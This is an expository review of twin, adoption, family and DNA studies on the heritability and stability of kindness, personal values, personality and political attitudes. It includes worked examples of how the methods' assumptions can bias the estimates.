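Genes may account for a larger share of stability over longer periods. In a 1993 study of young adults, McGue, Bacon and Lykken attributed about 80% of ten-year stability to genes. Their sample had only 127 pairs, but the pooled data also suggest this pattern. The environmental part shrank by about 0.007 for each additional year between measurements, while the genetic part declined by less than half as much.

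Briley and Tucker-Drob left shared environment out of their model because personality studies rarely find any effect of it, so most of any effect it did have would appear as genetic in these estimates. They also counted only additive genetic effects, because many of the original studies reported no other kind. The samples came mostly from northern Europe and the United States.

Agreeableness is the trait most relevant to concern for others. Its results differed only trivially from the average, with genes contributing slightly less to stability. But agreeableness describes temperament and manner, and someone can be agreeable without ranking other people's welfare above other goals.

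### Explanations for rising heritability

Heritability rises with age for parents' ratings of kindness, for toddlers' empathy and for political attitudes, but it falls or stays level for personality. Hur and Rushton saw signs that heritability rose with age in their Korean sample, though the effect of age was not statistically significant. Cognitive ability is the best-known example of rising heritability, and its stability also "increases dramatically over the life span" (Tucker-Drob and Briley, 2014, *Continuity of Genetic and Environmental Influences on Cognition Across the Life Span*).

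One explanation is that people choose surroundings that suit them. A toddler has little say in whom she meets, but a ten-year-old who likes looking after others can make friends who do the same, and they may make her kinder still. Identical twins tend to choose similar friends, so the twin model counts the friends' influence as genetic. This explanation fits political attitudes well, because people have far more control over whom they spend time with once they leave home. But it also implies that heritability should keep rising as people gain freedom, and the heritability of personality does not. A related idea is that people's behavior drifts over the years toward what their inherited drives make rewarding.

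Another explanation is that some genes begin to matter later. *Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins (LIST)*, which describes the plans for the Israeli cohort, notes that children's understanding of other people changes dramatically between ages 3 and 4½. If children differ genetically in how well they develop this understanding, those differences can affect their kindness only once the ability appears. This explanation predicts the genetic contribution to change found in TEDS, but children's choice of surroundings could also produce it. For example, a gene for sociability might affect kindness only after a child starts school and can pick her friends. Longitudinal twin data can't show which of these processes produces the new genetic influences.

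Better measurement can't explain the pattern in TEDS. Questionnaires may describe a seven-year-old more accurately than a two-year-old, which could raise heritability, but greater accuracy would raise A and C in the same proportion and lower E. In TEDS, C almost disappeared and E rose.

A change in rating habits, however, could. Suppose that nothing about the children's kindness changed except its average level, and that A, C and E were truly 0.61, 0.03 and 0.36 at both ages. Suppose also that differences in parents' generosity add 0.9 units of shared variance to the ratings at age 2. The total is then 1.9, and the estimates at age 2 become

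A = 0.61/1.9 = 0.32

C = (0.03 + 0.9)/1.9 = 0.49

E = 0.36/1.9 = 0.19

The real estimates were 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21. Rating habits that fade by age 7 would therefore reproduce nearly the whole change in the British figures. So would real influences of the home that fade by age 7, because the two are indistinguishable in the twin model. In either case, heritability doubles because variation from other sources shrinks, while genetic variation doesn't increase.

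Parents' rating habits probably don't explain the whole trend. They would have to account for almost half the variance in parents' ratings of two-year-olds, and they could not explain why genes contributed to change. The same trend appeared in Colorado, where independent observers scored the toddlers. The fading influence of the home probably helps explain the trends in both kindness and political attitudes, and new genetic influences probably do too, at least for kindness. The studies don't show how much each contributes.

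### The missing studies of personal values

Researchers have followed young people's values over time, but mostly without twins. For *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues surveyed 465 high-school students four times between ages 15 and 18, using a refined list of 19 values. On average, dominance over others and concern for nature became more important to them. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (2025) combines 13 longitudinal samples from seven cultures, with 7,126 children and adolescents. It tests whether young people whose values don't fit the usual pattern, in which compatible values go together, are more likely to change them later. Neither design can separate genetic from environmental sources of stability, because that requires relatives who differ in how much DNA they share.

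No published study seems to have tracked twins' personal values, as Schwartz defines them, over time and estimated how much of their stability is genetic. Twito and Knafo-Noam noted in 2020 that even research on the origins of values at a single point in time was lacking. The Australian scores for moral foundations were too unreliable to reveal much about stability.

Research on antisocial behavior is far ahead of research on prosocial behavior. Hur and Rushton counted more than 50 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behavior by 2007 and far fewer of prosocial behavior. *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems* covers 17,513 twin pairs from age 8 to about 30, and no study of adults' kindness or values comes close to that scale.

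Researchers therefore have to infer the sources of stability in values mostly from related traits. If values resemble personality, genes would account for a little over half of their stability in adults over five or six years, and lasting individual circumstances for most of the rest. Findings on political attitudes, the closest thing to values that researchers have followed in adult twins, are consistent with a substantial contribution from both sources. But people can revise a conviction after an argument or a conversion in a way they can't revise their extraversion, so the genetic share of stability could be considerably lower for values.

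The Israeli cohort is well placed to provide a direct estimate. Researchers have followed its twins since early childhood, and *The Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins (LIST) Reaches Adolescence* (Vertsberger, Abramson and Knafo-Noam, 2019) includes moral development among the study's topics. Asking the same twins about their values in adolescence and again in their twenties would also show whether genetic influence on values grows when people leave home, as it does for political attitudes.

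## Adoptees, twins reared apart and the influence of parents

Twin studies suggest that the shared environment (C) loses much of its influence on political attitudes once people leave home. They don't show how much of that influence came from parents, because C includes more than parenting. To isolate the parents' part, researchers also have to study the twins' parents, their non-twin siblings, or adopted children.

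### What parents and adoptees add to a study

Parental transmission is the effect of a parent's own trait on the child's trait through upbringing, not genes. Call its size *p*. If *p* is 0.15, a child whose mother scores one standard deviation higher will score 0.15 standard deviations higher, given the same genes. Since only parents in ordinary families also pass on genes,

r(adoptive parent and child) = *p*

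r(parent and child in an ordinary family) = *p* + A/2

The parent-child correlation in adoptive families therefore equals *p*, and the gap between the two correlations is half the heritability. The table continues the questionnaire example (A = 0.40), with *p* set to 0.15 for each parent and mothers and fathers no more alike than strangers.

| Pair | What makes them alike | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
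| Parent and child in an ordinary family | Half of A, and parental transmission | 0.35 |
| Adoptive parent and adopted child | Parental transmission | 0.15 |
| Birth parent and child adopted away | Half of A | 0.20 |
| Identical twins reared apart | All of A | 0.40 |

Influence of this size explains only 4.5% of the variance among children by itself, because each parent contributes *p*², or 0.0225. But in ordinary families, helpful parents provide a helpful home and also pass on genes that incline the child to be helpful. Behavior geneticists call this overlap passive gene-environment correlation, "passive" because the child does nothing to bring it about. It makes children differ more, since a child who gets the favorable genes usually gets the favorable home too.

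The size of this effect follows from the rule that the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of its parts. The covariance between a child's genes and the mother's influence is *p* × A/2, or 0.03. The father adds another 0.03, and doubling the total gives 0.12 (ignoring the same effect in the parents' own childhoods). Twins raised together share all of this 0.12 whether they are identical or fraternal, so it appears as shared environment in a twin study. The estimate of C would be 0.045 + 0.12, or about 0.17, and almost three quarters of that would come from the covariance between genes and upbringing.

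A modest parental influence can therefore produce a noticeable C. Alford, Funk and Hibbing found an average C of 0.16 and an average A of 0.32 across 28 political topics. A *p* of 0.15 would account for most of that C, even if schools and friends had no effect.

### Political attitudes in adoptive families

Researchers reported in the 1950s that first-time voters' choices of party and candidate closely matched their parents', and more than 100 studies have since found that parents and children hold similar attitudes. Nearly all of this research is on ordinary families, where the same parents provide both genes and upbringing. To separate the two influences, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, 2021) compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30.

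The families had taken part for many years in the *Sibling Interaction and Behavior Study (SIBS)*, a project of the Minnesota Center for Twin and Family Research that covers 409 adoptive and 208 other families. Researchers recruited them between 1998 and 2004, when the children were about 15. Each family had at least two adolescents no more than five years apart. The adopted children had joined their families before age two, at 4.7 months on average.

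In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby and colleagues measured seven political attitudes in parents and their grown children. Parents and children resembled each other strongly in both adoptive and biological families, so the resemblance could not all be genetic. In the fitted model, both parents had significant effects on most of the attitudes, through genes and also apart from genes. The largest genetic effects were on religiousness and social liberalism, and the largest effects of the parental environment were on political orientation and egalitarianism. The correlation between genes and environment also contributed.

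The large genetic effect on religiousness is compatible with children learning their religion at home, because how religious someone is differs from which religion they belong to. People over 30 have also had time to drift away from their parents' church or become more devout. The parents' large effect on political orientation fits the twin results more easily. Party identification had a C of 0.41 among American twins, and "Left-Right" was the only measure without genetic influence in the analysis of nine twin studies. People may learn from their parents where the family stands politically, while their inclinations about sex, authority or religion may be more inherited.

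The most notable result is that parents' influence was still detectable in people over 30, long after most had left home. That influence may not all date from childhood, because parents and grown children keep talking about politics. Some of the resemblance may also come from children who changed their parents' minds.

The comparison also assumes that adoptive parents influence their children as much as other parents do. If adoptive parents had less influence, because their children felt less similar to them or bonded with them later, the model would overstate genetic influence. In the example, a *p* of 0.10 in adoptive families and 0.15 in ordinary families would raise the estimate of A from 0.40 to 0.50.

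### Political engagement in Minnesota and Sweden

Holding an opinion takes less effort than acting on it, so parents might affect opinions and actions differently. In a study of political engagement, parents and grown children from the same Minnesota families rated on five-point scales how often they voted, contacted politicians and attended local government meetings, and how strongly they believed that citizens have a duty to stay informed and vote.

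The researchers used a regression to estimate how many points a child's answer rises for each additional point in the parents' average. This slope among adoptive families measures the effect of upbringing. The increase in slope from adoptive to biological families measures the effect of "pre-birth factors," meaning genes and the prenatal environment.

None of the four slopes among adoptive families differed significantly from zero. Biological families had a significantly steeper slope for the sense of civic duty and, by a looser standard, for contacting politicians. The results for voting and attending meetings were inconclusive. The evidence is weak because only one of the eight estimates of interest passed the usual 5% threshold, and eight independent tests would yield at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

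Sweden has much larger samples, because its registers record adoptions and researchers can match them to official voting records. *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting* (Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson, 2014) uses data on adoptees, their siblings, and both their biological and adoptive parents. Adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, even though they were about 40 and most knew nothing about those parents. They were also more likely to vote if their adoptive parents did, and the two effects were about equal. Parental characteristics such as education also predicted adoptees' turnout, so an educated home seems to encourage voting for reasons other than genes.

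Cesarini and colleagues also found that the adoptive home mattered more for adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote. One explanation is that a politically engaged home makes up for a weak inherited inclination to vote. Another is that turnout can't exceed 100%, and in Swedish national elections it is usually above 80% already. If 95% of adoptees whose biological mothers voted would vote in any home, adoptive parents could raise that figure by at most five points. They could raise it much more among the other adoptees if only 70% of those would otherwise vote.

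In either case, no single number describes how much the home matters, because its effect depends on the child's genes. A twin study would miss this, because the formulas for A, C and E assume that effects add up. It would count an interaction between genes and the shared home as part of A, since identical twins share both.

Oskarsson and other researchers later studied three national elections and found that adoptive parents had about twice as much effect on voting as biological parents. The effect of adoptive parents was largest among 18-year-olds, and that of biological parents was largest among people aged 50. This fits twin studies of political attitudes, in which the home's influence fades with age. Adoptive and biological parents had about equal effects on running for office, which is much rarer than voting.

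The Swedish and Minnesota results on voting differ, but the Swedish evidence is stronger because it comes from official records instead of people's own accounts and includes data on the biological parents. The Minnesota estimates are so imprecise that they hardly contradict the Swedish ones. The countries might also differ, since voting takes less effort in Sweden than in the United States, where people usually have to register first.

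### Selective placement and restricted range

Adoption separates genes from upbringing cleanly only if agencies place children at random, which they usually don't. Selective placement means matching a child's adoptive home to the birth parents, for example by education or social class. In *The Lost Study* (2013), Jay Joseph, a clinical psychologist and longtime critic of genetic research on behavior, quotes researchers from the Texas Adoption Project who thought selective placement was "an integral part of every adoption agency's operating procedures."

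Suppose that in the example, agencies place children so that birth parents and adoptive parents correlate at 0.30 in helpfulness. For simplicity, consider one parent of each kind. Birth parents now resemble the child through genes, and also because they resemble the adoptive parent who shapes the child:

r(birth parent and child) = A/2 + 0.30 × *p* = 0.20 + 0.045 = 0.245

Adoptive parents resemble the child through upbringing, and also because they resemble the person whose genes the child carries:

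r(adoptive parent and child) = *p* + 0.30 × A/2 = 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21

Doubling the correlation with birth parents overestimates heritability, giving 0.49 instead of 0.40, and the adoptive parents' influence appears to be 0.21 instead of 0.15. A researcher who has no data on birth parents and compares adoptive families with ordinary ones would underestimate heritability. The correlations of 0.35 in ordinary families and 0.21 in adoptive families differ by 0.14, and doubling that difference gives a heritability of 0.28.

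Researchers can check for selective placement when they have data on both the biological and the adoptive parents, as in Sweden. They can't do this in Minnesota, but most of the adoptees there came from abroad with little information about their background, so agencies had little to match on. Selective placement on political attitudes must therefore have been weak, and it probably does not explain why the adoptive parents and their grown children hold similar views.

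Another problem is that adoptive homes are unusually alike. Agencies turn down applicants who are very poor, violent or seriously ill, so adoptees rarely grow up in the worst homes, and they may be underrepresented in other kinds too. This restricted range lowers correlations even when parents' influence is unchanged, because smaller differences between parents explain less of the differences between children. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 10 points among parents in general but 7 among adoptive parents, a *p* of 0.15 will appear as a correlation of about 0.11.

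A regression slope is less vulnerable, because it measures how much the child's score changes per point of difference between parents, even if most parents' scores are close together. The Swedish and Minnesota analyses of engagement have this advantage. However, a slope can't show what happens outside the range of homes in the data. If neglect or violence makes children less kind but milder differences between homes hardly matter, a study of screened families would correctly find that the home has little effect, but that result wouldn't hold for all families.

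Restricted range probably matters less for political views than for personality or kindness. Agencies screen for income and stability, which both conservatives and liberals can have. But people who adopt may differ from other parents in religiousness.

### German twins with their parents and siblings

Researchers can also estimate parents' influence without adoptees by adding the parents and other siblings of twins, which avoids selective placement. The German panel TwinLife does this with a representative sample of families. Their analysis is called a nuclear twin family model, and it uses four comparisons:

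- Identical twins against fraternal twins shows genetic influence, as in the classical design.
- Fraternal twins against a twin and an ordinary sibling shows influences that only twins share. Both pairs share half of A, so if fraternal twins are more alike, being the same age or having the same friends must have contributed.
- Parents against children shows what passes from one generation to the next.
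- Mothers against fathers shows whether partners resemble each other.

Partners tend to resemble each other in politics, with an average correlation of 0.58 for political values in a 2023 meta-analysis. Fraternal twins born to them then share more than half of the genetic influences (A), while identical twins still share all of them, so a study of twins alone underestimates A and overestimates the influence of the shared environment (C). When researchers added parents and ordinary siblings to data on twins' political and social attitudes, and corrected for measurement error, they attributed more of the differences to genes than earlier studies had.

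Hufer and colleagues used such a model in the TwinLife study that found larger genetic effects on political orientation in young adults than in adolescents. The overlap between genes and upbringing was smaller in the young adults, as one would expect if parents' influence weakens once their children leave home.

Kandler, Instinske and Bell, in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, tested whether this also holds for authoritarianism and for the preference for group hierarchies. Their data covered 1,440 families, including 1,198 complete twin pairs, 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. Before analyzing the data, they predicted that genetic differences would grow with age and that the overlap between genes and upbringing would shrink.

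Neither prediction held, because both components stayed roughly constant across the three ages. The influence that only twins share grew, though the growth was significant only for authoritarianism. This influence was negligible at 15 and significant in both adult groups. Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins talk about politics more, with each other and with their friends, once they are old enough to vote. The result is unexpected, since the influence of the shared environment usually fades after adolescence, and it needs replication. The three groups were also born in different years, so differences between them might reflect the times they grew up in.

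Parents clearly mattered for authoritarianism. After correction for measurement error, the overlap between genes and upbringing accounted for 17% of the differences between people, and 16% in an earlier German sample. Parents had no detectable non-genetic influence on social dominance orientation, and individual experience explained 37% of the differences, compared with 14% for authoritarianism.

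Kandler and colleagues think the difference has to do with family life. Authoritarian attitudes concern obedience, discipline and convention, which come up daily at home and often go with religious practice. The question of whether some groups in society should rank above others comes up mostly outside the home. This could also explain why partners are more alike in authoritarianism, since couples who disagree about obedience would fight about how to raise their children.

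The exact percentages are uncertain. Each trait was measured by only four questions, with reliabilities (alpha) of 0.59 and 0.50, so the correction for measurement error is large. The corrected models also fit the data poorly by one of the two criteria the researchers had chosen. Even with four kinds of relatives, the model can't estimate every source of variation at once, so the researchers had to assume either that genes act only additively or that ordinary siblings share no influences of their own. But the contrast between the two traits is more credible than any single figure, because it appeared in all three ways of scoring the answers.

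### Twins reared apart

Identical twins raised in different families are, in principle, the most direct test of genetic influence. They share all of A and none of C, so their correlation equals the heritability. Subtracting it from the correlation for identical twins raised together gives C. In the questionnaire example, the correlations would be 0.40 for twins raised apart and 0.50 for twins raised together, so C would be 0.10.

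Waller and colleagues applied this approach to religion in 1990, with twins reared apart and together. In *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011) attributed 52% of the variation in religious values to genetic differences. That agrees with the large genetic effect on religiousness among the Minnesota adoptees' families.

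Critics object that many twins "reared apart" were not fully separated. Some lived together for months or years before they were separated, some grew up with different relatives who knew each other, and some had met and become close before researchers tested them. Selective placement can also make separate homes similar. An agency run by a church might place both twins with members of that church.

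This could matter a great deal for religion. Suppose that heritability (A) is 0.30, the shared environment (C) is 0.40, and the twins' separate homes are similar enough to produce half of the usual effect of a shared home. The twins would then correlate at 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and a researcher who took this as the heritability would overestimate it by 0.20.

Fraternal twins reared apart provide a check. In this example they would correlate at 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, and doubling the gap between the identical and fraternal correlations gives the right answer, 0.30. The check works only if identical and fraternal twins were separated equally well. It also needs many pairs, and twins reared apart are rare. The 52% estimate is therefore plausible but could be too high.

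In 1992, Keller and colleagues asked twins reared apart about six work values. Schermer and colleagues report that heritability in that study ranged from 0.18 for altruism to 0.56 for achievement. Four of the six values, though not altruism, also showed effects of a common environment. Twins who really grew up apart should show such effects only if their homes were similar, they had influenced each other, or their shared prenatal environment had a lasting effect. The result therefore gives some support to the critics.

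Schermer and colleagues found a much higher heritability for prosocial values, 0.63, in their own study of Canadian twins raised together. The twins ranked 36 values by importance. The 93 identical pairs correlated at 0.68 on prosocial values and the 50 same-sex fraternal pairs at 0.06. As with the older Korean children, Falconer's equations give an impossible heritability, here 1.24.

Wanting a job that helps others is different from ranking helpfulness above ambition in life generally, and both samples were small, so the gap between 0.18 and 0.63 doesn't show that living together inflates heritability estimates.

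### The Colorado Adoption Project

The result most at odds with twin research comes from the Colorado Adoption Project, which Robert Plomin and John DeFries began in the 1970s. They recruited birth parents around the time their children were born. The children joined their adoptive families at an average age of 29 days, so late separation is a much smaller problem than in most adoption studies. The project also followed 245 ordinary families for comparison.

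In 1998, Plomin and four colleagues reported on personality. Birth parents and adoptive parents had filled out a questionnaire on emotionality, activity, sociability and impulsivity when the children were born. The children answered a version for their age every year from 9 to 16, and at 16 they also took the parents' version.

Joseph reports that, across the four traits and all eight years, the average correlation between the 240 adoptees and their birth parents was 0.01. With their adoptive parents, it was 0.03. In ordinary families, where parents provided both genes and home, the correlation between parents and children was 0.07 when the children were 16.

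If heritability is 0.40, the average in twin studies of self-reported personality, the correlation with birth parents should be 0.20. It would be lower if genetic influences change between adolescence and adulthood, but a genetic correlation of 0.80 between the two ages would only reduce it to 0.16. For a single trait at one age, a correlation from 240 children has a standard error of about 0.065, and averaging four traits makes the estimate more precise. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation.

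Selective placement can't explain the result either, because it would raise the correlation with birth parents. Restricted range among adoptive homes would not lower the correlation much. The correlation was also far too low in ordinary families, where neither problem exists.

Plomin and his colleagues wrote that the correlations by themselves suggested "little effect of nature or nurture." But the model they fitted to the data from all the families gave an average heritability of 0.14. They proposed non-additive genetic effects to explain the gap between this and the twin figure.

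Joseph considers this reading a way of rescuing the twin studies. He objects that the researchers turned a correlation of practically zero into evidence for genes, although Plomin had warned in 1990 that something must be wrong with a model that finds genetic influence where the simple correlations show none. Joseph's strongest argument is that Plomin and DeFries had long called adoption the most powerful design in human behavior genetics, so they should have doubted the twin studies when the adoption results contradicted them. He thinks the twin results arise because identical twins experience more similar environments than fraternal twins do.

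He is right that the model gives the most genetic interpretation of the data. Doubling the correlation with birth parents gives a heritability of 0.02, and doubling the gap between ordinary and adoptive families gives 0.08. But his conclusion that genes have no influence is too strong. A heritability of 0.14 implies a correlation of 0.07 with birth parents, which is hard to distinguish from 0.01 in a study of this size. The Texas Adoption Project found correlations between birth parents and adoptees of 0.07 to 0.17, which correspond to heritabilities of 0.14 to 0.34.

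Joseph also warns against concluding from the correlation of 0.03 that adoptive parents have no effect on personality. An overprotective parent may make a child dependent, and a parent who beats a child may make the child depressed, even if the parent has neither trait. Correlating the same trait in parent and child misses such effects. The same limit applies to *p* in every study of attitudes. When children rebel against strict parents and become liberal, their parents have influenced them strongly, but the correlation falls.

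The Colorado result fits a wider pattern. In the meta-analysis *Heritability of personality*, family and adoption studies gave a heritability of 0.22, compared with 0.47 for twin studies. Of the three factors tested, study design made a significant difference, while gender and the theory of personality behind the questionnaire did not. Non-additive genetic effects or more similar treatment of identical twins could explain the gap.

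Identical twins reared apart could help distinguish the two explanations, since they share every combination of genes but not the same treatment at home. If they are as alike in personality as identical twins raised together, non-additive effects are the better explanation. The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart reported important genetic influences on personality, which is why it matters whether such twins were really separated, a point still in dispute. In 2023 Thomas Bouchard, who led the study, published a reply to Joseph's reanalysis of its IQ results.

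The near-zero correlations concern temperament, and the same project found a different result for political attitudes. According to *It's in Their Genes*, an article in the magazine *Adoptive Families*, a 2002 paper from the Colorado project found significant genetic influence on conservatism as early as age 12, along with a large effect of the family and other surroundings. The age is surprising because twin studies usually find such genetic influence only after adolescence. But the results from both the Colorado and Minnesota adoptees suggest that genetic influence on political attitudes is not just an artifact of comparing identical with fraternal twins.

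## Whether the twin method's estimates can be trusted

Even if genetic influence on political attitudes is real, twin studies may get its size wrong. Family and adoption studies of personality gave less than half the heritability that twin studies did.

Falconer's equations estimate A and C from two correlations, but very different causes can produce the same two correlations. Each row of the table gives hypothetical true values, followed by the estimates a researcher would calculate from the twins' scores. D is the share of variance due to non-additive genetic effects.

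| Case | True values | r(identical) | r(fraternal) | Reported A | Reported C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | A = 0.40, C = 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Unequal environments | A = 0.20, C = 0.30 for identical and 0.20 for fraternal twins | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Genes act differently in different homes | A = 0.25, C = 0.10, interaction = 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
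| Partners resemble each other | A = 0.40, C = 0.10, fraternal twins share 0.6 of the relevant variation | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Non-additive effects | A = 0.30, D = 0.20, C = 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Non-additive effects and a shared home | A = 0.30, D = 0.20, C = 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

In three of these cases, identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, so a researcher who has only their scores can't tell whether A is 0.40, 0.25 or 0.20.

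### Equal environments

The equal environments assumption is that identical twins are not alike merely because, as identical twins, people treat them more alike. It could fail if parents dress identical twins the same, or if identical twins spend more time together and copy each other. The equations double any such extra similarity:

reported A = true A + 2 × (C for identical twins − C for fraternal twins)

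If shared environment accounts for 0.30 of the variance in identical twins but 0.20 in fraternal twins, the twin method overestimates heritability (A) by 0.20. It also underestimates the home's influence, because its estimate of shared environment (C) is only 0.10. Twin studies usually find a large A and a small C, so critics regard the assumption that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments as the method's weakest point.

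The equal environments assumption fails only if people treat identical twins more alike *because* they are identical twins. If difficult children provoke harshness, as the British data on parenting suggest, parents will treat identical twins more alike because the twins behave more alike. Byrnes explains in *Heritability* that such an effect counts as genetic by definition, so it doesn't violate the assumption.

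Some parents are wrong about which type of twins they have, which creates a natural experiment. Suppose the table's case of unequal environments is true and parents' beliefs cause the inequality. Identical twins whose parents think they are fraternal would then correlate at 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, and fraternal twins whose parents think they are identical would correlate at 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. If parents' beliefs don't matter, the correlations would stay at 0.50 and 0.30. Distinguishing the two cases requires about 140 pairs of each misidentified type, and such pairs are uncommon.

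Turkheimer, in a passage Byrnes quotes, writes that such tests generally support the assumption as "at least reasonable," though he advises some skepticism. In a 2013 study of mislabeled twins in American and Swedish samples, Dalton Conley and colleagues also found that the usual estimates largely held up. Parents are more likely to mistake identical twins for fraternal when the twins differ noticeably. That should make mislabeled identical twins less alike and parents' beliefs look more important than they are, so the result is stronger than it looks. But mislabeled identical twins can still spend more time together than fraternal twins do, and the test can miss that source of similarity.

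Models that include other relatives have given much less reassuring results. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev describes one in The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*. In the late 1970s, Cloninger, Rice and Reich fitted a single model to IQ correlations among twins, siblings, adoptees, parents and spouses. Twins alone gave a heritability of 0.56, while the full model gave 0.33 and attributed another 0.27 to what parents pass on by raising their children. In the full model, identical twins also had a more similar environment than fraternal twins.

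Bingley and colleagues found an even larger drop in heritability in 2023, using Danish twins, their spouses and their children. Dropping the equal-environments assumption lowered the heritability of education from 0.41 to 0.10 and raised the share due to shared environment (C) from 0.18 to 0.49. They estimated the model on half of the twins and checked its fit on the other half. However, they had to assume instead that children share as much environment with an aunt or uncle by marriage as with one by blood. That might be wrong too, especially when an identical twin is close to the other twin's children.

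Education depends heavily on the family's social position, so these figures may not apply to kindness. They are more relevant to political attitudes, which parents influence directly.

### Partners who resemble each other

Assortative mating means that people tend to have children with partners who resemble them. If both parents are conservative partly for genetic reasons, the variants that one twin inherits from the mother tend to have similar effects to those the other twin inherits from the father. This raises the correlation between fraternal twins but not between identical twins, so the equations underestimate A and overestimate C.

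If people choose partners for the trait itself, the partners' genetic influences on it correlate at about the partner correlation times the heritability. For political values, the average partner correlation in the 2023 meta-analysis was 0.58. With a heritability of 0.40, the genetic correlation between partners is 0.58 × 0.40, or about 0.23. The genetic correlation between fraternal twins is then 0.5 plus half of 0.23, or about 0.62, close to the value in the table. A true heritability of 0.40 would appear as roughly 0.32, and a true C of 0.10 as 0.18. The same probably applies to religiousness, since people often marry within their religion.

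But partners may also be alike because they grew up in the same kind of neighborhood or went to the same university. Wolfram and Morris compared the two explanations in 2023 using data on education from 982 German families. Data from twins alone gave a heritability of 0.34. Adding parents and siblings raised the estimate to 0.51 if the model assumed that partners matched on education itself, but only to 0.36 if it assumed that they matched on social background. Both models fit the data equally well.

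In Norwegian data, accounting for partners had the opposite effect. Sunde and colleagues estimated the heritability of education at 0.50 from twins alone, 0.44 after adding the twins' partners, and 0.41 after also adding the twins' children. The traits partners matched on depended more on the family they grew up in than on their genes. The usual claim that assortative mating makes twin studies underestimate heritability therefore holds only for some kinds of matching. Couples could match on politics because people like partners who agree with them, because they meet partners in places where most people agree, or both.

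### Non-additive effects and effects that depend on the home

If D comes from pairs of variants, of which fraternal twins share only about a quarter, the equations give

reported A = true A + 1.5 × D

reported C = true C − D/2

If A is 0.30 and D is 0.20, a researcher would report a heritability of 0.60, which is more than A and D combined. If the true C is zero, the estimate of C will be negative, which reveals the problem. But if the true C is 0.10, the estimate will be zero and the fraternal correlation will be half the identical one, as it would be for a purely additive trait. Byrnes also points out that this pattern doesn't rule out mild non-additive effects, because a mild influence of the home can hide them.

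Byrnes thinks these effects are common in personality and behavior because of how traits combine, not because genes interact inside cells. He proposes that genes add up to produce basic traits, which combine in more complicated ways to produce what psychologists measure. He suspects, for example, that doctors diagnose antisocial personality disorder in two kinds of people, some with uncontrolled anger and others with low arousal. Similarly, people may seek company because they want others to love them or because they want others to fear them. A questionnaire about helping could work the same way if some people help out of sympathy and others to win admiration.

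If Byrnes's theory is right, individual gene interactions would be almost impossible to find. He imagines 1,000 variants that influence thrill-seeking and another 1,000 that influence bone strength, with the two traits multiplying to cause sports injuries. That makes a million interacting pairs, each with a tiny effect, so geneticists' failure to find particular pairs is weak evidence against his theory.

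He also cites a 1990 study by Bouchard and colleagues in which identical twins reared apart were almost exactly as similar in personality as those reared together. This result favors non-additive effects over unequal environments, to the extent that we can trust the twins were really separated.

A gene's effect can also depend on the home. Suppose a variant makes children defiant if their parents are harsh but has no effect if their parents are patient. Identical twins share all of this interaction and fraternal twins half of it on average, so twin studies count it as A. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* notes that DNA studies of unrelated people count the same interaction as E, because strangers with the same variant grew up in different homes. So the two methods would disagree even if researchers carried out both perfectly.

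Evidence for such interactions is mixed. Byrnes cites a 2020 adoption study of education by Halpern-Manners and colleagues, in which the effects of biological and adoptive parents added up without interacting, but the Swedish study of adoptees' voting found an interaction.

### Estimating heritability from DNA

Geneticists can now study genetic influences without using twins. In a genome-wide association study, they measure hundreds of thousands or millions of DNA variants in many people and test each variant for an association with the trait. Individual variants usually have tiny effects, so researchers also estimate the combined effect of all the measured variants.

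They do this by comparing strangers. Any two strangers are, by chance, slightly more or less similar genetically than the average pair. If the trait has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the product of two people's scores should on average equal

heritability × genetic similarity

If heritability is 0.30 and two people's genetic similarity is 0.01, the expected product of their standardized trait scores is 0.003. Chance differences are much larger than that in any single pair, but 350,000 people form about 60 billion pairs, which can be enough to detect so small an effect.

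Two things distort this estimate. One is population stratification, meaning that groups with different ancestry also differ in culture. Turkheimer's example is that a variant common among Asian Americans would be associated with using chopsticks in a mixed American sample, even though the variant doesn't affect chopstick use. The other is that parents' genes affect the home they provide. A child's variants are then associated with the child's education partly because parents who carry the same variants read to the child more.

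Within-family methods remove most of both distortions. Full siblings share half of their variable DNA on average, but the share varies by chance, mostly between about 42% and 58%. With a heritability of 0.40, siblings who share 55% should correlate 0.04 higher than siblings who share 45%. Parents don't know which of their children share more DNA, so they can't treat them more alike because of it, and the equal environments assumption becomes unnecessary. However, detecting such a small difference takes very large samples.

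Researchers can also use parents' DNA to separate what a child inherited by chance from what the whole family shares. *The MoBa cohort study provides a clearer picture of how genes influence our lives*, from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, reports on DNA from the mother, father and child in more than 44,000 families. Children's own DNA seemed to explain 31% of the variation in national test scores, but only 22% once the researchers included the parents' DNA.

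### DNA evidence on personality, empathy and politics

The best DNA evidence on agreeableness, a trait close to kindness, comes from personality research. In *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues combined 46 samples, totaling 611,037 to 1.14 million people depending on the trait, and found 1,260 variants associated with personality. Common variants explained about 4.8% of the differences in agreeableness, the lowest figure for any of the five broad personality traits, according to Telecinco's *¿Cuánto de tus padres hay en tu carácter?* (2026). Correcting for unreliable questionnaires raised the figure to about 9.3%, still about a fifth of the average twin estimate for personality.

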